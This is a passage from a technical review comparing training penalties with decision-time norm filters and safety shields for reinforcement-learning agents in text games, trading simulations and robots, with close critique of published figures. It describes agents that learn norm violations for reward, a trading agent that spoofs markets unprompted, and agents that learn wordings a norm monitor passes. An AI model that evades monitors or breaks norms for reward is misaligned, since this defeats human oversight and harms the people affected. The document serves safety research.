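With only 30 stories, the differences in fault score are too small to mean much. The largest model's fall in ETHICS accuracy is harder to dismiss. Training the same model on points alone left its accuracy at 77.5%, so the moral reward seems to be responsible, and Singh found that the model's answers had changed but were not garbled. A penalty changes the model itself, and some of the changes may be unintended.

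The choice of training game may explain part of the mixed record. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, trained a language model on purely numerical games and reduced its harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. This worked with repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, but not with two-player reciprocity games, which include the prisoner's dilemma.

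Other researchers reward what the model writes about a moral question. *MoralReason* (2025) trained a model to reason through dilemmas within a chosen ethical framework. On dilemmas unlike those in training, its score for agreement with duty-based ethics rose by 0.450 to 0.657, but the method had trouble with virtue ethics. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) trained one model for each of five moral values and used a classifier's probability as the reward, which is closer to a norm penalty with a learned norm model. But it scored answers to questions, and an agent that gives good answers may still break norms when it acts.

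### Tuning the weight, and learning by doing wrong

The most common complaint about penalties is that their weight is hard to set. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that an agent trained on a sum of rewards may follow one reward and ignore the other, or compromise in a way that neither meets the norm nor finishes the task. Tennant and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew every payoff in advance, and a penalty of 3 easily outweighs a one-point gain from breaking the norm. In real tasks, the payoffs are rarely all known in advance.

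The constrained version is the standard reply, but it only partly answers the complaint. People can discuss a limit such as "one theft in a thousand games" without knowing how the game awards points. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. They added a second procedure that tunes the multiplier's rate during training. On *Witness*, it lowered immorality whether the multiplier started at 5 or 10, but on *Moonmist* it helped only from 10. The best setting for the new procedure also varied from game to game, so some of the tuning has just moved to the procedure itself. Soft filters need a weight too, so only an outright ban avoids the complaint.

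The other objection is about the thefts in the first table. Hendrycks and colleagues write that agents "should not have to learn that murder is bad via trial and error", but an agent that learns only from penalties has to learn in roughly that way. Supporters of penalties can reply that nobody gets hurt in a game or a simulator, and that the agent learns what violations lead to, which an agent under a strict ban never does.

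An agent trained with penalties does not have to commit every violation to learn to avoid it. Text-game agents take the wording of a command as input, so a penalty for "steal key" should also lower the value they assign to "steal purse". Li and colleagues' moral network rates every available action, including ones the agent has not tried, though it learns its ratings from actions the agent did take. Tennant and colleagues point out that a pretrained language model starts with some common sense about the world, which could reduce how much it has to explore.

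These replies are good enough for training in simulation. They are much weaker for an agent that learns among real people, where even three thefts are unacceptable. In that setting, the designer needs something that stops the action itself.

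## The case for filtering actions as they are chosen

A norm filter intervenes when an agent chooses a flagged action, before the action can harm anyone. Supporters argue that this keeps the agent from violating the norm to gain reward and reduces violations from the start of training. They add that people can inspect each veto and that one norm model can be used with many agents.

### A conscience instead of a price

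Hendrycks and colleagues call their filter an artificial conscience, because people's consciences guide them even when behaving well is inconvenient. A penalty deters an agent from stealing treasure only if it outweighs the gain, but a ban applies however much the treasure is worth.

A ban also works before the agent has learned anything. In Jiminy Cricket, the filtered agent had a lower rate of immoral actions than the unfiltered one throughout training. By the end, its average Immorality was 1.90, compared with 3.13, and it completed almost as much of the games (3.64% against 3.68%). The paper's text reports a 64% reduction in Immorality, but its figures give 39%. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, although two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for half of the average drop. A filter added only after training lacks this early advantage, because the agent has already committed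 violations while learning.

Filtering can make an agent's decisions easier to inspect. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) objects that the only justification for a decision by an agent trained on rewards is that it maximized the reward, which is uninformative. A filter can record the blocked command, its score and the threshold. If the agent's Q-values estimate task points alone, the record can also include the veto's expected loss in task points, which is the Q-value of the blocked command minus that of the best permitted one. An auditor might read that the filter blocked "take key" with a score of 0.52 against a threshold of 0.39, at an expected loss of one point.

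An auditor can't tell from the record why the classifier produced 0.52, because a neural classifier doesn't output reasons. Decisions made by filters built on written rules are easier to explain. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a "normative supervisor" that derives the permissible actions from an explicit set of duties, using a logic that allows for exceptions. An auditor can trace its vetoes to particular duties, but someone has to write the duties down first.

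One norm classifier can serve many agents. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same classifier and threshold in all 25 games, though the classifier was trained on everyday anecdotes rather than on the games. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on one set of games and applied them to agents for ten others. A penalty can also reuse a norm model, but only a filter added after training avoids having to train every agent with it.

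### From approval buttons to policy shaping

The idea of changing an agent's choices instead of its rewards comes from research in which a person watches an agent and presses buttons to approve or disapprove, and a program learns to predict the person's reaction to any action. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of giving those predictions to an agent that also learns from task reward. The agent had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. One method added the predicted approval to the reward. Another added it to the Q-values only when the agent picked an action, so the agent still learned from the unaltered task reward. This method did best overall. Turning the approval into a potential-based reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, had the least effect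 of the eight.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four most successful methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. The two methods that affected only the choice of action beat the others on both tasks. Adding approval to the reward made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at its best setting. A method that changed both the choice and the learning update came in between. They argue that altering the reward steers the agent only indirectly and distorts the values it learns, while influencing the choice of action steers it directly and leaves those values accurate.

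These results support norm filters less than they seem to. Knox and Stone used the trainer's approval as a hint about how to do the task, and they measured success by task reward. They also gradually reduced the hint's influence, by 2% per game in the 2010 experiments, so that the task reward would eventually determine the agent's behavior. A norm often conflicts with the task, and a designer doesn't want its influence to fade.

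In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, gave the approach its name. They objected to turning "that's right" into a number of points at all, since nobody knows how many points it should be. Their method treats each reaction as a label on the action, correct with some probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

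C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one net "right" label gives an action a probability of 0.80, and two give it 0.94. The labels for all the actions in a situation produce a second policy. The agent multiplies its own probability for each action by that policy's probability, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Griffith and colleagues tested this on tiny versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the trainer. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without feedback. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, their method gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for adding feedback to the reward. When only 55% of the Pac-Man labels were right, their method did about as well as no feedback (−0.01), while adding feedback to the reward did much worse (−0.47). Adding feedback to the reward also sent the Frogger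 agent into endless loops if each piece of feedback was worth more than one point. But in Pac-Man with half the actions labelled and 80% of those labels correct, the 2010 method of adding approval to the Q-values at the moment of choice did better than theirs (0.25 against 0.13).

The norm filters of 2021 kept the name "policy shaping" but replaced the human trainer with a classifier. The meaning of the labels also changed. For Griffith and colleagues, "wrong" meant that an action was a poor way to win the game, but an action that a norm model labels wrong may be the best way to win.

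### Three filtering rules

Suppose the agent in the guardroom has three commands. "Steal key" has a Q-value of 4. "Lift rug", which sometimes uncovers a spare key, has 3, and "turn back" has 2. The norm model scores them 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05, where 1 means certainly immoral. Lifting the rug breaks no norm, so its score of 0.30 is noise.

A thresholded ban subtracts a large constant from the Q-value of any command whose score exceeds a threshold. Jiminy Cricket used a constant of 10 and a threshold of 0.39:

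new Q = Q − 10 if the score is above 0.39; otherwise new Q = Q

A soft filter subtracts a multiple of the score itself:

new Q = Q − 10 × score

Interpolation, the rule that Mujtaba and colleagues use, leaves the Q-values alone. It first converts the norm model's outputs into a policy of their own, which gives high probability to commands with low scores. It then averages the two policies with a weight α between 0 and 1:

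new policy = (1 − α) × task policy + α × norm policy

The table gives the chance of each command when the agent chooses in proportion to the exponential of its Q-values.

| | Steal key | Lift rug | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Thresholded ban | 0.01% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Soft filter | 0.1% | 18.2% | 81.7% |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 33.5% | 17.7% | 48.8% |

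The ban and the soft filter both nearly eliminate the theft, but the soft filter also steers the agent away from the rug. It turns the noisy 0.25 gap between the scores of "lift rug" and "turn back" into a 2.5-point difference in Q-value, which outweighs the one-point task advantage of lifting the rug. The ban penalizes neither command, so the agent follows its own ranking. The ban's threshold also makes it stricter on borderline violations. If "take key" scores 0.5, the ban subtracts 10 and the soft filter only 5.

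The experiments support this. In Jiminy Cricket, the soft filter had a higher Immorality than the thresholded ban (2.42 versus 1.90) and completed less of the games (3.08% versus 3.64%). Hendrycks and colleagues ran the soft filter at only one strength, so the test was narrow. A smaller multiplier might have improved completion, though probably with more violations.

The filter still needs a threshold, which lets a command that scores 0.38 through unchanged and blocks one that scores 0.40. Hendrycks and colleagues needed the benchmark's labels to find the threshold that gave their 10% false-alarm rate. A designer without labelled examples from the agent's environment would have to guess where to set it.

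Subtracting a constant from the Q-values of flagged actions also doesn't fully prohibit them. In the earlier road example, stealing was worth 10 and turning back 2. Subtracting 10 lowers stealing to 0, but an agent that chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of their Q-values would still steal 12% of the time. The constant has to be well above the largest gap between Q-values. An action mask avoids this problem by giving flagged commands a probability of zero.

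Interpolation is the weakest of the three as a prohibition. However certain the norm model is, an agent with α at 0.5 keeps at least half of its original probability of stealing. Mujtaba and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues for the method, but the 2013 paper multiplies the two policies instead of averaging them. With multiplication, a low probability under either policy can bring an action's final probability close to zero, which averaging does not allow. Multiplying would have cut the probability of theft in this example to about 3%.

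Interpolation gives the designer one simple setting, α, that works the same way whatever the scale of the rewards. In MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues applied it to one kind of violation at a time. On a scale where random play scores 100, killing fell from 162 for the unfiltered agent to 101 at α = 0.5 and 50 at α = 1. Average points fell from 29.7 to 15.6 and then 11.9. Random play earns 12.0 points, so at α = 0.5 the agent had already lost about four-fifths of what it gained by learning the games.

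### Five moral dimensions instead of one

A single score cannot show whether a command is cruel, dishonest or disloyal. Sagar, in *Patronus*, a recent paper from TU Delft in the Netherlands, proposes a filter called MFT Patronus that keeps such concerns apart. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with a vice such as harm or cheating. A language model, Qwen3-14B, labelled the morally relevant moments in five Jiminy Cricket games in advance. The filter then computes

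new Q = Q − 10 × (sum over the five foundations of weight × (vice − virtue))

where vice and virtue are each 0 or 1. In the basic version, every weight is 0.2.

Even with the 10, an action that involves one vice loses only 2 points of Q-value, so the rule does not ban it. If the labels marked the theft of the guard's key only as cheating, the agent in the table above would still steal the key 21% of the time. The rule also rewards virtues, so an act of care can cancel out an act of cheating.

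Sagar trained each agent for up to 10,000 steps and counted vices and virtues per percentage point of game completed.

| | Completion | Vices per point | Vices per point, without *Enchanter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6.55% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Jiminy Cricket filter | 5.00% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MFT Patronus | 6.29% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Virtues also rose, from 0.01 to 0.07 per point, but the gain almost disappears without *Enchanter*, where it came from a labelling error. When the player tries to walk into danger, the game blocks the move and displays a warning, which the language model had labelled as care by the player.

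Vices still fall after this correction, but the comparison with the older filter is uneven. MFT Patronus reads prepared labels, much as an oracle does, while the older filter had to classify each command from its text. Sagar also used the same labels to score the results. The labels are unreliable too. Sagar checked 150 of them, fully agreed with 71% and found 19% entirely wrong. A fairer test of the five dimensions would compare them with a single good-or-bad score computed from the same labels, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

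The five dimensions provide a partial reason for each veto and a separate weight for each concern. Sagar trained further agents with weights taken from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The agent with liberal weights, which put the most emphasis on care, did the least harm (0.79, against 0.88 with conservative weights). Cheating did not follow the weights in the same way, perhaps because the agents happened to explore different things.

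### Running costs, repeated mistakes and bad options

Critics of filters point out that the norm model has to run at every step, usually on every available command. Hendrycks and colleagues could run theirs alongside the agent only because they had cut the agent's peak memory use from 9.1 to 2.5 gigabytes. A designer can reduce the computation by letting the agent choose first and checking only the chosen action, which takes one verdict per step. If the norm model takes only the command as input, as in Jiminy Cricket, a program can also store the verdict on a command such as "I steal key." and reuse it.

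Repeated misclassification is a more serious problem. If the norm model passes "borrow key", the filter lets that theft through every time, and if it wrongly flags "lift rug", the agent may never find the spare key. False alarms can be very common when violations are rare. Mujtaba and colleagues had roughly 100 examples of killing and nearly 20,000 choices without it. A classifier with their average accuracy and recall would catch about 90 of the killings and wrongly flag more than 2,000 other choices. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider missed violations worse, but the false alarms probably help explain why their agents lost so many points.

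The formula of Griffith and colleagues helps little with such mistakes because it relies on several independent labels for an action, and a classifier gives the same answer whenever it is given the same words. A filter could average the scores of several paraphrases, which would help with errors that depend on wording. Supporters can also reply that a consistent mistake is easy to find in the record of vetoes, and that a correction takes effect at the agent's next choice.

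Sometimes the norm model flags every command. The thresholded ban then subtracts 10 from every Q-value, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the agent chooses as if it had no filter. The standard remedy in safe reinforcement learning, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* calls a post-shield, is to substitute a safe default when the agent picks a barred action. In a text game, "wait" is usually a safe default, but not when someone needs help, such as when the guard is choking.

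How often this matters depends on the environment. In Jiminy Cricket, the filter with an oracle reduced Immorality to 0.13, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remainder to situations the agent could not avoid. The problem is worse in MACHIAVELLI because the lists of choices are short. An agent there that read the correct labels still killed 30% as often as a random player. Mujtaba and colleagues note that the alternative to a grave violation is often a milder one, such as deceiving someone instead of killing them, so a filter against one vice can push the agent towards another. Even a harmless alternative can leave the agent stuck, as in the room with the key.

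The hardest objection to answer is that the filter works before anyone knows an action's consequences. The good results with an oracle don't settle this, because the Jiminy Cricket oracle, as Sagar describes it, uses the label of the situation that each candidate action leads to, which an ordinary norm model doesn't have.

A filter at decision time can at least take an agent's earlier actions into account. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studies spoofing, an offence that no single order reveals. A spoofer buys shares, places further bids that he means to cancel, waits for the apparent demand to raise the price, and sells. Byrd therefore trained a detector on sequences of 20 actions in a simulated stock market. Before each action, the filter uses the detector to score every candidate together with the agent's recent actions, so the same sale may pass or count as spoofing depending on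 what preceded it. A trading agent that sought only profit learned to spoof by itself. When the detector guided both its rewards and its choices, the agent avoided spoofing and still made money, so the filter only partly explains this result.

Byrd's rule for combining the scores multiplies each Q-value by one minus the detector's score, which works only when Q-values are positive. If a flagged action has a Q-value of −3 and a detector score of 0.9, the rule raises its Q-value to −0.3, making the action more attractive. The re-ranking rule that Al Nahian and colleagues used can fail in the same way, since it multiplies an action's raw score, which may be negative, by the norm model's verdict.

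A norm model with access to the agent's history can flag a harmful action if that history contains a warning. For example, if the agent has read a notice that the lever floods the cellar, the model can flag "pull lever". Without such a notice, the first sign of harm is the game's response, and the agent can then learn only from a judgment of the outcome.

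## The case for using both

A designer can also combine the two approaches by training the policy so that it seldom needs correcting and keeping a filter for the cases it gets wrong.

Suppose an agent trained only for points tries to steal on 95 of every 100 visits to the guardroom, and the filter catches four attempts in five. The agent still steals 19 times. If training cuts the attempts to 5, the same filter lets through 1. This assumes the filter catches the remaining attempts equally well, which is optimistic if it uses the same norm model that guided the training.

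Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where a safety filter overrides actions that would cause a crash or break a limit such as a maximum speed. The filter usually replaces an unsafe action with a safe one instead of removing it from a list of options.

### Training for fewer corrections

The simplest design is to train the agent with the filter in place. At each step the policy proposes an action, the filter replaces it if it would violate a norm, the agent carries out the resulting action, and the learning program updates the policy. This prevents violations during training, but the agent may learn little about which proposals were bad. Suppose the filter turns every "steal key" into "turn back". Both proposals then earn 2 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer "turn back", and if it chooses in proportion to the exponential of its Q-values, it proposes the theft half the time.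 *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

The program can instead record the action the agent actually carried out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for value estimates, because otherwise the program credits outcomes to actions that never happened. But then the agent gets no feedback on "steal key".

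A charge for each correction supplies the missing feedback:

reward = task reward − α × size of the correction

For a robot, the penalty is usually the squared distance between the proposed action and the one the filter substituted. Text commands have no comparable distance between them, so a text-game designer might subtract a fixed number of points for each veto. With a penalty of 1, proposing the theft is worth 1 point and turning back is worth 2.

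This charge can be much smaller than a norm penalty, which had to exceed 8 in the guardroom. The filter has already removed the gain from stealing, so any charge above zero makes turning back the better choice. If the filter randomly misses one theft in five, the charge has to exceed 2, compared with 10 for a norm penalty without a filter.

A policy can also learn to imitate its own filtered behavior. The designer runs the agent with the filter on, records each situation and the action the agent finally took, and trains the policy to produce that action without the filter. But because the filter keeps the agent away from situations where it might break a norm, the records contain few examples of how to act in them. For example, an agent that has learned to take the long road never enters the guardroom, so its records won't show it leaving the key alone.

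Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, address this gap for teams of robots that must not collide. Their program generates near-collisions, computes what the filter would do in each, and trains the policy on the results without moving a robot. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, whereas robots trained by a standard algorithm with the filter on collided in 98% of episodes once it was off. The method was less reliable when the robots observed the whole scene, with collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of collision, but it holds only if the generated situations cover those the robots actually meet. A designer of norm-following agents would likewise need to generate temptations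 that cover those the agents actually meet.

GALAD is the nearest example with a norm model, although it imitates transcripts of human and expert play instead of its own play. Ammanabrolu and colleagues multiply each example's weight in training by one minus Delphi's probability that the action is bad. A command with a 90% probability of being bad therefore counts a tenth as much as one with a probability of zero. They chose this design partly because Delphi is about 100 times larger than GALAD's command generator and takes too much computation to run at every step.

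### A theorem about perfect filters

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that using a perfect filter during training does not limit an agent's long-run performance on its task, though designers often worry that filtering will.

They define a situation as safe if some way of acting from it avoids failure forever, and an action as safe if it is certain to lead to another safe situation. Their perfect filter always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action proposed to it unchanged.

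With such a filter, the agent never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that would converge in ordinary games of this type also converges in the filtered game. Finally, if the trained policy is within ε of the best possible score in the filtered game, then for every safe starting situation s,

V(policy run through the filter, s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and V* is the most that any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

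The proof of this last part uses both properties of the filter. The filter outputs only safe actions, so the agent can't score higher through it than some safe policy could. It also leaves safe actions unchanged, so every safe policy is still available. The best score through the filter is therefore the same as the best score of any safe policy. In the road example, that score is 7 points, which the agent gets by taking the long road.

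The theorem also requires training to start in safe situations, rewards to be bounded, and the game's rules and the filter to stay fixed. The filter must also remain on when the agent is in use. The guarantee does not cover the policy without the filter, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes, and an optimal policy may keep proposing thefts that the filter replaces with other actions. Oh and colleagues do not penalize the agent for corrections, and neither does *FAITH* (2026), which trains robots through a learned filter. Such a penalty would be compatible with the theorem, though, because the best safe policy can avoid it by proposing only safe actions.

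Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two tasks: driving to a goal past pillars and circling quickly inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a stop. There were no violations with this filter in five training runs of each task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and needed less computation. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. The filtered agents' final scores matched or beat those of the unfiltered ones. The comparison with one unfiltered method, a constrained one, is weak because its policy network had 64 units per layer, while the others had 256.

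*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player contests in which both players commit to safe actions. In simulation, four-legged robots trained and run with the same filter won more games than robots trained with any of eight other safety methods.

### Where a norm model falls short

A learned norm model fails the most important conditions because it misses violations and blocks acceptable actions. Suppose a solution takes 20 acceptable commands and the filter wrongly flags 10% of such commands, as in Jiminy Cricket. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the filter allows all 20 is only 12%. The best policy under such a filter may score well below the best policy that breaks no norms.

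A norm model that scores one command at a time also doesn't look ahead. It would let the agent enter a room where every way forward breaks a norm, which a perfect filter would prevent. The car's first filter avoided this problem by simulating what would happen next.

A fixed classifier meets the condition that the filter stay the same. But if the designer later updates it to reflect different norms, the agent is in a new filtered game, and its old policy may no longer be best.

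The theorem therefore answers the general objection that filtering must hurt performance, but it doesn't show that a particular norm filter is harmless. The car's simpler filter is somewhat encouraging, since it was imperfect and still reduced violations without lowering the final score. But a collision is much easier to define than a broken norm, so a norm filter may not work as well.

### A drone and a drifting car

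An earlier study, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), tested correction penalties directly on a simulated drone trained to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits.

They changed ordinary training in three ways. The filter corrected the drone's actions, training penalized the squared size of each correction, and every flight started from a state in which the filter could find a safe way to continue. The table compares ordinary training with training that included all three changes. Scores are out of 250.

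| Training | Score with filter on | Score with filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| With filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| With filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| With filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

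The filter almost eliminated violations during training, but it barely improved the final score. The best filtered version beat the best ordinary one by about 4 points, but scores varied by about 14 points either way.

The penalty mattered more when the policy acted on its own. With α at 1, the policy was almost useless without the filter. With α at 10, removing the filter didn't change the average score, although individual results varied widely. The highest penalty lowered the score, so the penalty still needs tuning. Every version broke the limits at least sometimes when the filter was off, so a good score did not mean the policy had learned to comply.

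Training with the filter also reduced chattering, in which a policy repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter repeatedly pushes back. With α at 1, the drone's control inputs changed less than half as fast as they did after ordinary training without a penalty. On a real drone, training with the filter at the same α scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for ordinary training without a penalty. Ordinary training with a penalty of 1 for violations scored 312, so most of the improvement was possible without a filter in training.

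A filter can also end up correcting less over training even when training doesn't penalize corrections. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a planner for a simulated car that drifts around bends. The planner proposes how tightly to turn, and the filter adjusts the proposal to keep the car on the track. They show three episodes from different stages of training. In the first, the filter made large adjustments, but the car still strayed so far that the episode ended early. The adjustments were smaller in the second episode and smaller still in the third.

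The planner's reward already fell whenever the car strayed from its path, so the planner learned from the task itself much of what the filter enforced. The task often doesn't teach what a norm filter enforces. In the guardroom, for example, the task rewards the theft that the filter forbids.

### Why fewer corrections are not proof

A falling number of corrections suggests that the agent has internalized the norm, but there are other explanations. In the guardroom,

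corrections per game = visits to the room per game × share of visits with an attempted theft × share of attempts that the filter catches

Only the middle term, the share of visits on which the agent attempts the theft, describes what it does when tempted. Suppose this share is 90% and the filter catches 80% of attempts. If the agent enters the room in 95 games out of 100, the filter makes about 68 corrections. If the agent then learns to prefer the long road and enters in only 5 games, corrections drop to about 4, even though it still attempts the theft on 90% of its visits. The catch rate can also fall, if the agent learns wordings that the norm model passes.

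A better measure is to start the agent in the room many times, with the filter on, and count its attempts per visit. This removes the effect of the road, but it still depends on the norm model detecting an attempt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could drop the car's filter after enough training to save computing time, but they don't report testing this.

### Dependence on the filter

An agent trained with a filter may come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and found that this sometimes happened, depending partly on the random seed. In one set of simulated spacecraft dockings, agents succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Penalizing interventions during training made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

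*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty in a simple navigation task. Agents trained only inside the filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with it and 38.7% without it, which was worse than the 51.4% for agents trained with neither. Adding a safety reward that penalized corrections and unsafe proposals raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%. However, agents trained with that reward and no filter reached 91.9%, so the agents seem to have learned almost entirely from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented accidents during training.

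Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that dependence is not a problem if the filter stays on. That is a good answer for a filter that rarely fails but a poor one for a norm model, because whenever the model misses a theft, only the policy's own restraint can prevent it. An agent that attempts the theft on every visit and relies on a filter that catches four in five will steal on one visit in five. A designer who wants the policy and the filter to back each other up therefore needs a correction charge, imitation or some other training that reduces attempts.

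### Current practice with language models

Anthropic combines training with separate safeguards for its Claude language models. It trains the models on a written constitution, which it published in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*. In June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced the release of Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards only loosely resemble a norm filter, because they redirect a user's request, while a norm filter blocks an action that the agent might choose.

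## Direct comparisons of norm violations and task scores

Five studies have compared different methods on the same tasks. In two, which used the Jiminy Cricket games, a filter led to fewer violations than a penalty. In the third, changing the reward prevented violence more reliably than re-ranking the agent's actions. The fourth compared two kinds of filter, and the one active during training kept far more of the task score. In the fifth, agents defended simulated computer networks. A reward bonus worked well on small networks but often failed on large ones, where a filter still worked but greatly reduced task reward.

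None of the five comparisons is a clean test. A fair test would give the training penalty and the decision-time filter the same norm model, run each at several strengths, and compare violations at equal task scores. When each design is run at only one strength, the result may reflect the strengths the researchers chose.

### A weak penalty and a strong one

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the penalty and the filter with the same agent, classifier and threshold in all 25 Jiminy Cricket games, then tested both again with an oracle.

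| | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Completion hardly varies, so the Immorality figures compare the penalty and the filter at nearly equal task scores. With the classifier, the penalty cut Immorality by 31% and the filter by 39%. With the oracle, the penalty left almost ten times as much Immorality as the filter.

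The filter did better in 18 games and the penalty in 7. Two games, *Moonmist* and *Suspect*, account for 44% of the average gap between the designs. Each method had only one run per game and starting point, so the gap of 0.25 could in principle be noise. That is less likely because Ammanabrolu and colleagues later reran the same filter with five random seeds and got nearly the same average Immorality on the 24 games that both teams used, 1.92 compared with 1.91 originally. Scores for single games changed much more, by 0.83 for *Cutthroats*, so the per-game results mean little. Nobody has repeated the penalty runs in the same way.

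The bigger problem is that the two designs differed greatly in strength. The penalty was 0.5 points per flagged act, while the filter subtracted 10 from the Q-value. In a game with a single decision, where the two are directly comparable, the penalty leaves a flagged command with 61% of its original odds against the alternatives, and the filter leaves it with about 0.005%. Penalties can add up over a long game, since an act that leads to further violations is penalized for those too, but they would have to add up a great deal to match the filter.

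Two games show why the size of the penalty matters. In *Starcross*, the agents made no progress with or without a norm model, so they had little to gain from breaking norms. There the small penalty cut Immorality from 10.76 to 1.37, slightly below the filter's 1.47. In *Suspect*, the penalty cut it from 5.62 to 3.62 with the classifier and to 3.55 with the oracle. Correct labels hardly helped, so the classifier's mistakes probably weren't what limited the penalty's effect. The filter with an oracle reached 0.08. A larger penalty might have closed much of that gap, but Hendrycks and colleagues report only one size.

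The quality of the norm model mattered more than the choice between a penalty and a filter. A penalty with perfect labels had a lower Immorality score (1.26) than a filter with the real classifier (1.90). Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the filter with a different classifier, which flags situations it estimates to be unpleasant. This classifier was worse at spotting immoral commands, and Immorality rose to 2.44, a larger change than replacing the filter with a penalty produced. However, the gravest acts, such as killing, fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per playthrough.

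Ammanabrolu and colleagues also used Jiminy Cricket in their GALAD experiments, but tested a much stronger penalty. They added either a penalty or a filter to their agent, using a smaller version of Delphi as the norm model for both. They ran every version with five seeds and counted harmful acts without weighting them by severity.

The filter version did better than the penalty version on both measures. It had a lower harm score (1.33 against 1.53) and completed more of the games (3.54% against 2.45%), and the difference in completion is large. Its harm score was also lower when the acts were weighted by severity (1.78 against 2.02).

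This time the paper lists a weight of 10 for both designs, but the weight has a different effect in each. In the filter, it amounts to a near-ban, as before. In the penalty, it takes away up to 10 points for a single step, 20 times the penalty in the earlier experiment. The loss was also proportional to the norm model's score, with no threshold to screen out small scores, so an agent would lose a whole point for a harmless command that scored 0.1. An agent that loses a little on most steps may even do best by ending the game early, which could explain some of the shortfall in completion.

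Ammanabrolu and colleagues' more general explanation is that penalties and filters both make the agent solve two problems at once, which adds noise to training. GALAD did slightly better with neither addition than with either one, with a harm score of 1.26 and 3.76% completion. But its command generator had already learned from Delphi to avoid harmful commands, so the penalty and the filter could only reduce the harm that remained. An agent without that training might have gained more from either.

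Results for individual games vary a lot around the averages. The penalty version did less harm than the filter version in 9 of the 25 games, but in 5 of those it also completed less. In *Moonmist*, for example, its harm score was 1.34 against the filter version's 2.53, and its completion was 5.46% against 8.75%. An agent that completes less of a game has fewer chances to do harm, so these five games don't show that the penalty taught better behavior. In *Planetfall* and *Plundered Hearts*, the penalty version did less harm and completed more.

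A few completion figures for the version of GALAD trained with the penalty look odd. It completed 5.40% of *Trinity*, while every other version completed between 1.43% and 1.61%. In *Suspended*, it gained points while all the others lost them. The agent could have made real discoveries in these games, but the odd figures are another reason to rely on the averages.

The two experiments tested one penalty that was probably too small and one that was probably too large. The small penalty left more violations than the filter at the same task completion, while the large one reduced completion by about a third and still caused more harm than the filter. The second result is the better evidence for filters, because a penalty that strong should at least have caused less harm. A penalty of 2 or 5 points, with a threshold, might have done as well as the filter.

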